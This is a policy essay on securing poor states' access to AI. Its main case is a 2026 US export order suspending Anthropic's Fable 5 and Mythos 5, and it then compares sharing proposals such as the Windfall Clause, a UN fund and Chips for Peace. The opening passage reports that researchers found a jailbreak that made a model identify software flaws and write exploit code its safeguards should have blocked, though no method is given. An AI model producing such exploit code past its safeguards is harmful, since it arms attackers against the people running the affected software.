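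The government feared that attackers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. They used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes his account and also reports that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for that suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the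 jailbreak.

Anthropic objected to both the facts and the procedure. Its statement, reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026), said that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release anything if governments recalled models on such grounds. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company wanted this power to rest on a transparent and fair process set out in law.

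The published evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. The government's general worry was still reasonable, because Anthropic itself says that no safeguard is perfect and that someone will probably find a far more serious jailbreak one day. A guarantee of access therefore can't simply forbid suspensions.

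Access came back in stages, with Americans first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which the department called "trusted partners" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union was still negotiating for access in early July.

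Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the authority plausible but called the letter "standardless". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. It also noted that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, yet applied to foreigners from every country. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

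No court ruled on the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose Canadian programmers had lost access, sued the US on 23 June (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm that it dropped the suit once the models returned.

### Reactions abroad

Some of the loudest complaints came from rich allies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can unplug it. Canada's government had received Mythos access earlier that month, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) quotes a Canadian AI executive who called the ban a "massive wake-up call". Indian business leaders were divided. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use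 smaller open models, including Chinese ones (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Others thought India should concentrate on building applications, according to Outlook Business.

African governments had even less influence over events. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council writes that they learned of the order from the news on Monday morning, three days late, and had nowhere to appeal. She compares the episode to the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad. iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had already published draft AI policies that called reliance on American technology companies a threat.

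Schoemaker argues in *The Off-Switch Problem* that people who work on development had paid too much attention to cost and infrastructure and too little to revocability, the risk that users will lose access they already have and can afford. He describes a fraud-detection team, a farm-advice startup and a public helpline that were building on the models on Friday and couldn't use them on Saturday.

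Such cases must have been rare. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Abdillahi accepts that few institutions depended on it. Most of them could have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. A floor defined as a list of tasks would probably still have been met, since a nurse doesn't need Mythos to check a dose. The directive did more damage to people using the newest models for security, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing them when it lost access. The bigger concern for poor countries is that a single department stopped foreign access within hours, by a secret letter, and could try the same with a model their clinics do rely on.

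### Is dependence a wrong in itself?

Much of the anger continued after the models came back, which suggests that people objected to the power as well as to its use. A theory from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains why they might. He defends republicanism, an old tradition (unrelated to the American party) that defines freedom as living without a master. *Republicanism* (1997) argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion. A slave whose kindly master never gives him an order is still unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission. He also has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit's 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples* extends the idea to states, which stronger states or multinational companies can dominate.

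Suppose a finance ministry runs its tax system on a foreign model and never loses access. Its officials still know who could cut them off, so they may hesitate to fine the company or vote against its home country at the United Nations. For Pettit, the wrong is that they are subject to this power at all. More generous access would leave the power in place and give them more to lose.

But if all dependence were domination, ordinary trade would be unjust, because every country that trades depends on others. Japan imports nearly all its oil, and hardly anyone thinks its suppliers wrong it by selling.

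A state that needs AI is at a supplier's mercy only if it cannot switch to another, which is roughly Schoemaker's view too. If a state runs its clinics and tax office on one company's model, and the company doubles its price or the company's government asks for a favour, the state must either agree or go back to paper records. A state that buys from three companies and has tested its software on all three models needs AI just as much, but it can move its work within days if one supplier makes unreasonable demands.

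It also matters which side would suffer more if the exchange ended. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1945 that a country gains power over a trading partner when the partner would find it harder to do without the trade. Oil exporters need Japan's money, but losing Malawi as a customer would barely affect a frontier developer.

The number of suppliers can overstate how secure a state's access is, though. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting the state off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three are American and one order would cover them all, the chance is 5%. The June directive named only Anthropic, but OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request, so the risks are not independent.

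States can also turn to Chinese models, which American export controls can't reach. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best of them could do most of what Fable 5 did. Abdillahi warns that switching to Chinese suppliers replaces one foreign dependency with another, and that their models come with content controls that suit the Chinese state. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone, but a state that can use either country's models is still freer than one that can use only one, because each supplier knows the customer can go to the other.

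The longer people have relied on a service, the more notice and help the provider owes them if it withdraws it. A developer might say that withdrawal makes nobody worse off, because the clinic had no AI before. That may be true in the first week, but after five years the clinic may have stopped training people to do the work by hand, and it can't easily go back.

Pettit's argument gives poor states a reason to want guarantees, but it rarely gives them a reason to refuse help that comes without them. A patient is better off with a diagnosis that depends on a foreign company's goodwill than with no diagnosis. The argument also doesn't require a provider's government to give up all control. An order issued under published standards, with reasons that affected foreigners could challenge, would have been far less arbitrary than the letter of 12 June, even if it had suspended the same models.

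### COVAX, a floor that states have tried

States have already tried to guarantee each other a minimum supply of a scarce good. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. Each participating country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. Further doses would then be allocated according to need.

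COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. The first shipment, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion, but it did not deliver its billionth dose until mid-January 2022. By then about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with roughly three quarters in high-income countries. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies, and its organisers credited it with preventing an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones.

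Although impressive for an aid programme, that record is poor for a guarantee, because a vaccine does much less good after the wave of infections has passed.

COVAX fell behind partly because rich states had ordered directly from manufacturers before it had enough money to compete, and the manufacturers served those states first. It also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports, and the institute didn't resume shipments to COVAX until late November. Many doses that rich countries later donated arrived at short notice and close to expiry, so clinics struggled to use them.

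The entitlement was clear, but the other parts of a guarantee were weak or missing. Donors chose how much to give. Nothing prevented an export ban, and a country stuck at 5% could not claim the rest from anyone. In both March 2021 and June 2026, a government stopped a supplier that had already agreed to deliver.

The 20% rule drew criticism even before the first dose was given. *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* (Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues, 2020) argued that giving countries equal percentages ignores differences in need. It proposed giving priority first to preventing early deaths, then to limiting economic and social damage, and then to stopping transmission. Peru and Ghana, for example, have similar populations, so the rule entitled them to similar numbers of doses, but by the end of 2021 Peru had recorded more than 200,000 Covid-19 deaths and Ghana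 about 1,300. Ghana surely left many deaths unrecorded, but hardly enough to close that gap.

Defenders of the rule could reply that in 2020 nobody knew where the virus would strike next, every country had health workers to protect, and rich states were more likely to join a scheme that also promised them something. These are decent reasons for equal treatment at the start of an epidemic, but they are weaker for AI. The AI equivalent of the 20% rule would be an equal allowance of tokens per person, and the needs that should modify it, such as a shortage of doctors or teachers, are fairly stable and already known.

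Emanuel and colleagues would also let governments favour their own residents up to a point. A country could keep the vaccine it needed to bring its epidemic under control, but not hoard doses so that its people could live just as before. A security exception for AI could follow the same principle by letting a government suspend only the access it must to stop a serious attack.

### Ways to make a floor hold

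Only an agreement between states can bind a supplier's government, so a treaty is the natural protection against export orders. The state giving the guarantee would spend little money but give up some freedom of action. Governments will insist on a security exception, and a loose one would make the guarantee useless. The main treaty on trade in goods lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and similar wording would have permitted the June directive. A tighter clause could require a government that invokes it to give reasons within days, accept review by an independent panel, and let essential services keep running on an older model or another provider. Even so, a small state can't do much if a great power breaks its word. Abdillahi therefore wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc. They could start at once, whereas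 she thinks building their own AI capacity could take five to ten years.

Prepaid contracts guard against higher prices and donors who lose interest, but the donor has to pay early and the developer has to reserve compute that it might have sold for more. COVAX showed that a signed order doesn't help once exports stop, but a third party could hold the payment and release it to another supplier if the first one fails. For a country of 20 million people, whose token allowance was priced earlier at $96 million a year, a three-month reserve would be $24 million.

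A locally hosted copy is safe only if the recipient controls it. Abdillahi explains that American export law generally applies to American companies and technology even abroad, so an order from Washington could reach an American company's servers in Nairobi. If a Kenyan ministry holds the weights and runs them on its own machines, nobody abroad can switch the model off. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) recommends small open models on the phones that health workers already carry, with frontier models as an extra. Vota concedes that chips and base models would still come from abroad.

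A developer would lose fewer sales by lending a closed model's weights to a single ministry than by publishing them, but lending would add a risk of theft. The developer's government might also have to approve the transfer because, according to Rozenshtein, export controls fit weights more clearly than any other part of a model.

Several states could share the cost of the machines needed to run copies of a model. The UN Development Programme's timbuktoo initiative is setting up computing centres in Africa for startups and universities to share. A donor to such a pool pays for chips and electricity and loses the option of switching the machines off, though the country that hosts them gains some power over the other members. Running existing models this way is far cheaper than building new ones, which a floor doesn't require. Reed reports an estimate by the policy analyst Anton Leicht that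 a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models.

Buying from several suppliers is probably the cheapest protection. The recipient has to keep its software working on at least two models and test both in its own languages. Schoemaker proposes that governments write open standards and exit rights into their purchasing contracts. Suppliers lose the profit they make from customers who can't leave, and their home governments lose some influence.

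| Device | Protects best against | Main weakness | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Export orders | Broad security exceptions, weak enforcement | Freedom to cut off access |
| Prepaid contract | Price rises, loss of donor interest | An export order can override it | Money in advance, reserved compute |
| Local copy held by the recipient | Any later cut-off | The model becomes outdated | Lost sales and permanent loss of control |
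| Pooled compute | Loss of foreign cloud services | Slow to build, power of the host state | Chips, electricity, loss of an off switch |
| Several suppliers | Pressure from any one of them | One government may control them all | Profit and influence from captive customers |

A poor state could combine a modest local model for the listed tasks with a second supplier and a reserve fund for heavier work. Access to cyberdefence tools is harder to guarantee because the tools have to be recent. A stored copy soon loses its value, so the state would need a treaty or a strong bargaining position to keep getting new ones.

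The arrangements that best secure a recipient's access also leave the giver with the least control. A ministry with its own copy of a model can keep using it after a change of government in Washington or Beijing, but no outsider can take the copy away if the ministry starts using it to track down dissidents.

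## Proposals for sharing AI between states

Researchers, UN officials, AI executives and governments have all proposed plans for sharing AI between states. Some would share profits, some would share models or compute, and others would trade access for safety rules and political support. Each plan's value to a poor state depends on whether it sets a floor, whether that floor is secure, what conditions come with it, and whether recipients get a vote.

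### A share of enormous profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a legal promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever grew larger than any company could expect without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The company would sign it long before it owed anything.

The sample schedule works like an income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company that made a profit of $200 billion, which would be among the largest annual profits in history, would owe $0.8 billion. One that made $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion.

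Someone would then have to distribute the money. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise this income floor as more money came in. If it divided $251 billion equally among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get a little over $300 a year. The trust would guarantee income rather than access to AI, but people without electricity might well prefer the income.

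The best time to ask a company for such a promise is when it thinks a windfall is unlikely, because the promise then costs it little. If the windfall comes, the company will have a strong reason to avoid paying. *England & Wales & Windfalls* examines the clause under English law and warns that a developer could avoid triggering it by paying dividends. It suggests writing the clause's purpose into the contract, requiring good faith, and expressly forbidding the obvious ways to avoid payment. A trust would also help, since it could sue on behalf of people who don't know about the contract.

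The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects to this approach, which lets a few people become rich and then redistributes some of the money. It favours spreading skills and economic power beforehand, so that less needs redistributing later. Timing matters greatly for poor states, which under the sample schedule would get almost nothing while AI was reshaping the industries they compete in, and a large payment only after one company had become dominant. No frontier developer appears to have signed the clause, so it does not yet provide a guaranteed floor.

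### A global fund for AI

The UN's plan would start much sooner. In 2024 an advisory body to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres detailed the plan in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop frontier models. The fund would mainly help countries in the bottom tier reach what he called a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some compute, data and skilled people, models they can adapt, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

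Guterres put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion, which would support a group of countries for two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would give most of it voluntarily. He also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, $2 trillion of transactions would yield $1 billion. One precedent is Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets.

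A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the beneficiaries and others would guide the spending, and independent experts would assess investments. Grants could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres offers as a model. The Global Fund pays out as countries meet agreed targets, and recipient governments sit on its board alongside donors.

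If the $3 billion fund were shared equally among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. For a country of 20 million people, that would buy about four months of the modest token allowance priced earlier at $96 million a year. So the fund couldn't pay for everyone's access, but it could pay for a national AI centre, some servers and a good deal of training.

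Guterres also expects the minimum to be about the same size in every state at first. This makes sense if the aim is for every state to have a few people who understand AI and can negotiate about it. If the claim to AI access belongs to individuals, similar minimums are harder to justify, because Ethiopia has more than ten thousand times as many people as Tuvalu.

The floor would also be insecure, because contributions would be voluntary and Guterres suggested making the fund temporary. He did mention a way to legally bind donors. For childhood vaccines, governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sold bonds against those pledges, and Gavi got the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The same method would suit power lines, schools and language data better than chips, because donors would still be paying for the chips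 long after they were obsolete.

The fund has made little progress. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said that "our target is $3 billion", which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. In July he promised to present recommendations soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) shows that the fund was still a proposal in late November, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. No donor appears to have pledged any money.

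In 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but Guterres's report warned that several such announcements had no clear source of money. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from it or any similar scheme.

### Shared models and shared machines

A government that receives money still has to find someone willing to sell it a suitable model. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative to do this for many countries at once. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, funded by member states and development programmes. It could buy access from existing developers, pay them to build what poor countries need, or develop its own models. Local businesses, charities and governments would help it find out what people wanted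 and why they weren't already using AI.

Gavi similarly promises manufacturers in advance that it will buy a vaccine in bulk, which makes the vaccine worth developing for customers who could not place such an order alone. A Collaborative might promise to spend $50 million on use of the first model to pass a medical test in twenty African languages, an offer no single health ministry could make.

Buying access is far more realistic than building frontier models, given what they cost. But a Collaborative that only bought access from American companies could lose it suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign customers did. Ho and colleagues mention another precedent that might help, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, which keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails. An AI equivalent would keep open-weight models ready on its own machines. These models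 would be somewhat out of date, but a clinic that lost its usual access could use them by the next morning.

Ho and colleagues also describe a more ambitious purpose, which they call speculative. Membership could reward states that accept stricter AI regulation or limit military AI, and a well-equipped neutral coalition might make falling behind in a race between great powers less frightening. Members could also use the Collaborative's models to fix flaws in critical software before attackers found them. The Collaborative is still only a proposal, and poor members' influence would depend on whether votes were based on contributions.

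Other plans would share only computing power. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommended shared access to computing power, regional hubs, and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme to pay for them. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

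Pooling saves money because few users need their machines all the time. Suppose five countries each need 100 chips at their busiest but only 30 on average. They would have to buy 500 if each bought its own. If they shared and were busiest at different times, 250 might be enough. But neighbouring countries tend to be busy at the same times of day, so a regional pool would save less unless it ran non-urgent work, such as transcribing archives, at night.

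A regional pool would guarantee its members a minimum amount of compute, and if the region owned the chips, no foreign cloud provider could switch it off. The pool would still need models from some developer. The proposal has no announced budget, and its backers will have to decide how members would divide chip time when demand exceeds supply.

The broadest plan is Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This makes political sense, because a poor state is more likely to accept such limits if it also receives money and skills. But the training and technology transfer can undermine the limits, since an engineer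 who learns to adapt a model for farm advice also learns much of what she would need to remove its safeguards. The framework is a set of options for negotiators, without members or a budget, so whether it produced a guaranteed floor would depend on which options they chose.

### Access in exchange for cooperation

O'Keefe returned to the subject in 2024 with Chips for Peace, a proposal named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. He suggested that the United States and its allies, which control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, form a coalition to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep states outside the coalition from undermining the rules. Control over chips would give the coalition leverage, and the shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation.

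This could be an excellent deal for a poor state with no frontier developers, since it would give up little by agreeing to regulate an industry it doesn't have. For the same reason, the coalition would gain little from admitting it. The coalition would care far more about states that could build dangerous models, make chips or host large data centres. A scheme that rewards restraint will therefore tend to give most to states with AI capabilities to restrain, although O'Keefe wanted the benefits to spread widely.

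In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a bargain in which a coalition of democracies would offer AI's benefits to other countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. The coalition would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from adversaries, and use that lead to gain military superiority. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the benefits than continuing to compete.

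Amodei's essay also hopes for very fast growth in poor countries, and nothing suggests this concern is insincere. But the bargain guarantees no minimum level of access, and access would depend on a government's foreign policy. People living under a dictator have the least influence over that policy and would lose access because of it. Amodei also runs a company that would profit from the coalition's lead, so he isn't a neutral judge of who should have that lead.

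Under both bargains, a state may have to give up something now, such as a chip deal with China, for benefits that arrive over many years. Meanwhile the coalition's lead grows, which makes it easier for the coalition to break the agreement without consequences. Trading in small steps would reduce this risk. For instance, the coalition could put a year's compute under a third party's control before the recipient changes any law, then renew it as long as both sides keep their word. Hardly anyone has worked out how to hold a coalition to an agreement once it no longer needs its partners.

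### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages. Under the programme, groups of American companies combine chips, data centres, models and applications, name the countries they want to sell to, and can receive federal help with loans and guarantees. The buyer still has to pay, though it may be able to borrow at a lower interest rate. The programme provides nothing to countries that can't pay or that no company chooses.

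The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it had 24 signatories after its June summit. None of the ten that had just joined, including Germany, Panama and Kazakhstan, is a low-income country. The group's fund plans three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million, beginning with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. This may be useful, but it has little to do with giving clinics in countries such as Malawi access to AI.

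The G7, a club of large rich democracies, met in France days after foreigners lost access to Fable 5. Its leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the leading American models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). For a state, being a trusted partner would be better than having access that an order could end at any time. But the supplier would choose the partners and could drop them later. Poor states with small security agencies would also find it hardest to prove that they could keep a powerful model safe. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the summit's discussions, but none of the least developed countries.

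As the G7 meeting ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. China also offers developing countries cheap or free models, along with training and infrastructure. Chen (2026) says in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that the package is also a bid for more influence over how the world governs AI.

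Some governments prefer China's approach of providing access to AI before regulating it, whereas Chips for Peace puts regulation first. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries must first get a chance to use the technology.

China's offer is as easy to withdraw as any American one, except for open-weight models that a ministry has already downloaded. Beijing could stop training programmes or delay chips, and Chinese companies could stop publishing weights. The new organisation should at least give its members a seat, but that will matter less than it sounds if companies that answer to the Chinese government still own the useful assets.

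### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Sets a floor? | Is it secure? | Conditions on recipients | Do recipients vote? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause and Trust | Of income, after a windfall | Partly, by contract | None central to the plan | Undecided | No known frontier signatory |
| UN global fund | Of basic capacity | No, voluntary and perhaps temporary | Possibly results | Represented on steering committee | Proposed, no known pledges |
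| Frontier AI Collaborative | Could set one | Only with its own reserve | Possibly safety rules | Depends on its rules | Idea |
| Regional compute pools | Of compute | Mostly, if the region owns the chips | To be negotiated | Probably, as co-owners | Proposed in November |
| Chips for Peace | No fixed minimum | Only as far as the coalition keeps its word | Safety rules and export limits | Probably, as members | Idea |
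| Amodei's coalition | No | No | Political support | No sign of one | Idea |
| US packages and trusted partners | No | No | Payment or trusted status | No | Packages promoted, partner access discussed |
| China's offer | No fixed minimum | Downloaded weights only | Few stated | A seat for members of the new organisation | 29 founding signatories |

The proposals that would guarantee poor states a minimum level of access are unfunded, and no government that could pay for such a floor has committed to one. A poor state could still combine several of the proposals to get useful access. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on a regional pool of chips, with staff trained through the UN fund, and use an American service for harder work.

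### Why would rich states pay?

Many rich states endorse sharing AI in general terms. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that "AI's promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) notes that the initiatives it highlighted were voluntary and non-binding. That September, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Poor states can evidently get the subject discussed, but this hasn't led to a pledge.

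The American government openly opposes anything that looks like global control. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Even politicians on the American left tend to think of the gains as national. A bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders finds that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must benefit humanity. That premise would support a global fund at least as well as a national one, but the bill would create an American wealth fund, citing funds in Texas and Alaska as precedents.

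Cost can't be the main obstacle to sharing, because the UN fund's $3 billion is about 0.4% of what five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. Rich states also have selfish reasons to share, such as gaining customers, making software safer and acting before a rival does. The United States and China have even reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, so they can cooperate when each expects to gain.

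These reasons favour some recipients over others. Panama has a canal and Kazakhstan has minerals, while Chad has little that an AI power wants. AI powers acting out of self-interest may therefore share a great deal without guaranteeing a floor, which has to include the countries nobody is competing for.

A pooled fund would stop donors from picking favourites, because each donor pays towards the whole list of recipients. Such a fund doesn't need every rich state to join. France and a few others started the airline ticket charge that helps fund Unitaid without the United States. Europe, Japan and the Gulf states could finance regional compute and open-weight models in the same way, if the United States allowed the chips to be exported. But they couldn't guarantee access to the best closed American models, so a guaranteed minimum of good but slightly older AI is much more feasible than guaranteed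 access to frontier models.

Platforms might hesitate to join a voluntary levy while their competitors stayed out, but at 0.05% the disadvantage would be five cents on a $100 sale.

### Does sharing spread the danger?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the models best able to defend against dangerous AI are probably general-purpose models that would also be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. A Collaborative would have to give many countries the benefit of such a model without letting its weights leak, and every additional site and official makes a leak more likely. They suggest giving the Collaborative a clear mandate and strict security, and ensuring that members understand the risks before they join.

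The danger varies greatly between the proposals, depending on how much each adds to what recipients could get without it. Cash from a windfall trust wouldn't give anyone a new way to attack a power grid. The UN's minimum capacity consists of modest hardware and existing models, which a competent criminal could already rent or download. Because open-weight models are so close to the frontier, most of these schemes would add very little.

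The objection is much stronger against giving states early access to closed models with advanced hacking or biological abilities, or handing over those models' weights. A sharing scheme can exclude both, just as a guaranteed floor can, and most recipients would lose little.

Refusing to share has its own risks. A state shut out of American services will probably turn to open-weight models, whose developers can't see an attack in progress or close an account. And if the benefits of AI persuade states to adopt safety rules, as O'Keefe hopes, withholding those benefits would leave more of the world unregulated.

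Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing could slow research and delay benefits for everyone, including poor countries, if it takes key resources away from frontier developers. This would be a serious argument against giving away a tenth of the world's compute, but it is a very weak one against a $3 billion fund.

### Sharing as a tool of influence

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI sharing to foreign aid, which donors have long used to win friends, and think AI could matter more for the balance of power. A government that falls out with one aid donor can turn to many others, but few countries besides the United States and China can supply AI resources at scale. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect that sharing, on its present course, will strengthen these two leaders and force recipients to choose sides.

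Earlier promises to share benefits with poor countries went badly. Poor countries that supplied genetic resources for medical research often failed to get a share of the resulting products. The UN declared that the exploration of space should benefit all humankind, yet most poor countries still have little share in the space economy.

Rivalry between the two gives recipients some bargaining power, but only while they can take both offers. A poor state should therefore resist an exclusive contract even when it is the more generous offer.

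Countries with large markets can ask AI companies for more. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could demand terms that help other countries too. This is possible, though India might reasonably use its leverage to help Indians first. Small states would have to bargain as a bloc to get similar terms.

Buyers can also set conditions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the November summit that her government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. At the same summit, President Macron of France argued in a video message that developers should have to accept security principles before selling in a market. A supplier can easily give the buyer an off switch and still have one itself.

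## When access may be conditioned on how it is used

Mottley wanted the power to cut off a foreign model because it might harm her country. A supplier may want the same power because a government might use the model to harm its own people or its neighbours. Few people would object if a provider stopped an interior ministry from using its AI to read opposition politicians' messages, but many would object if it stopped nurses from using it to check doses until their government changed its vote at the United Nations. Whether a condition is objectionable depends partly on what the provider asks for and partly on whether the recipient already had a right to access.

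### Four kinds of condition

A provider can attach four kinds of condition to access:

- A use condition makes access depend on what the recipient does with it. The recipient may not use the model to track dissidents, for example.
- A safety condition concerns how carefully the recipient handles the model, for instance by protecting passwords and reporting attacks.
- A policy condition asks for a change that has nothing to do with AI, such as lower tariffs.
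- An alignment condition asks for political loyalty, such as a vote at the UN or a promise not to buy Chinese chips.

A use condition can still serve the provider's own interests. Dennis and colleagues point out that requiring a recipient to use only the provider's cloud could keep it from developing its own technology. They cite the Clean Development Mechanism, a climate scheme that brought green technology to poorer countries. Many of its projects came with intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs.

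In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court distinguished between conditions that define what a programme pays for and conditions that use the money to influence what recipients do outside the programme. The case concerned a 2003 law that funded work against HIV/AIDS around the world. The law forbade recipients to spend the money on promoting prostitution, and it also required most of them to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some aid groups objected to the second condition, partly because it would make it harder to work with prostitutes. Six of the eight justices who took part struck that condition down as a violation of free speech.

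Use conditions and most safety conditions define what the access is for, while policy and alignment conditions use the access as leverage. But the justices admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because a government can always redefine its programme to include the condition. A state that wanted votes could call its scheme "AI for friendly democracies" and make loyalty an entry requirement. It helps to check whether the scheme could achieve its stated purpose without the condition. The AIDS law already banned the use of its money to promote prostitution, so the pledge had to serve some other purpose.

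The ruling protected American organisations. In 2020 the same court held that their foreign affiliates had no such right and could be made to take the pledge.

### Threats, offers and baselines

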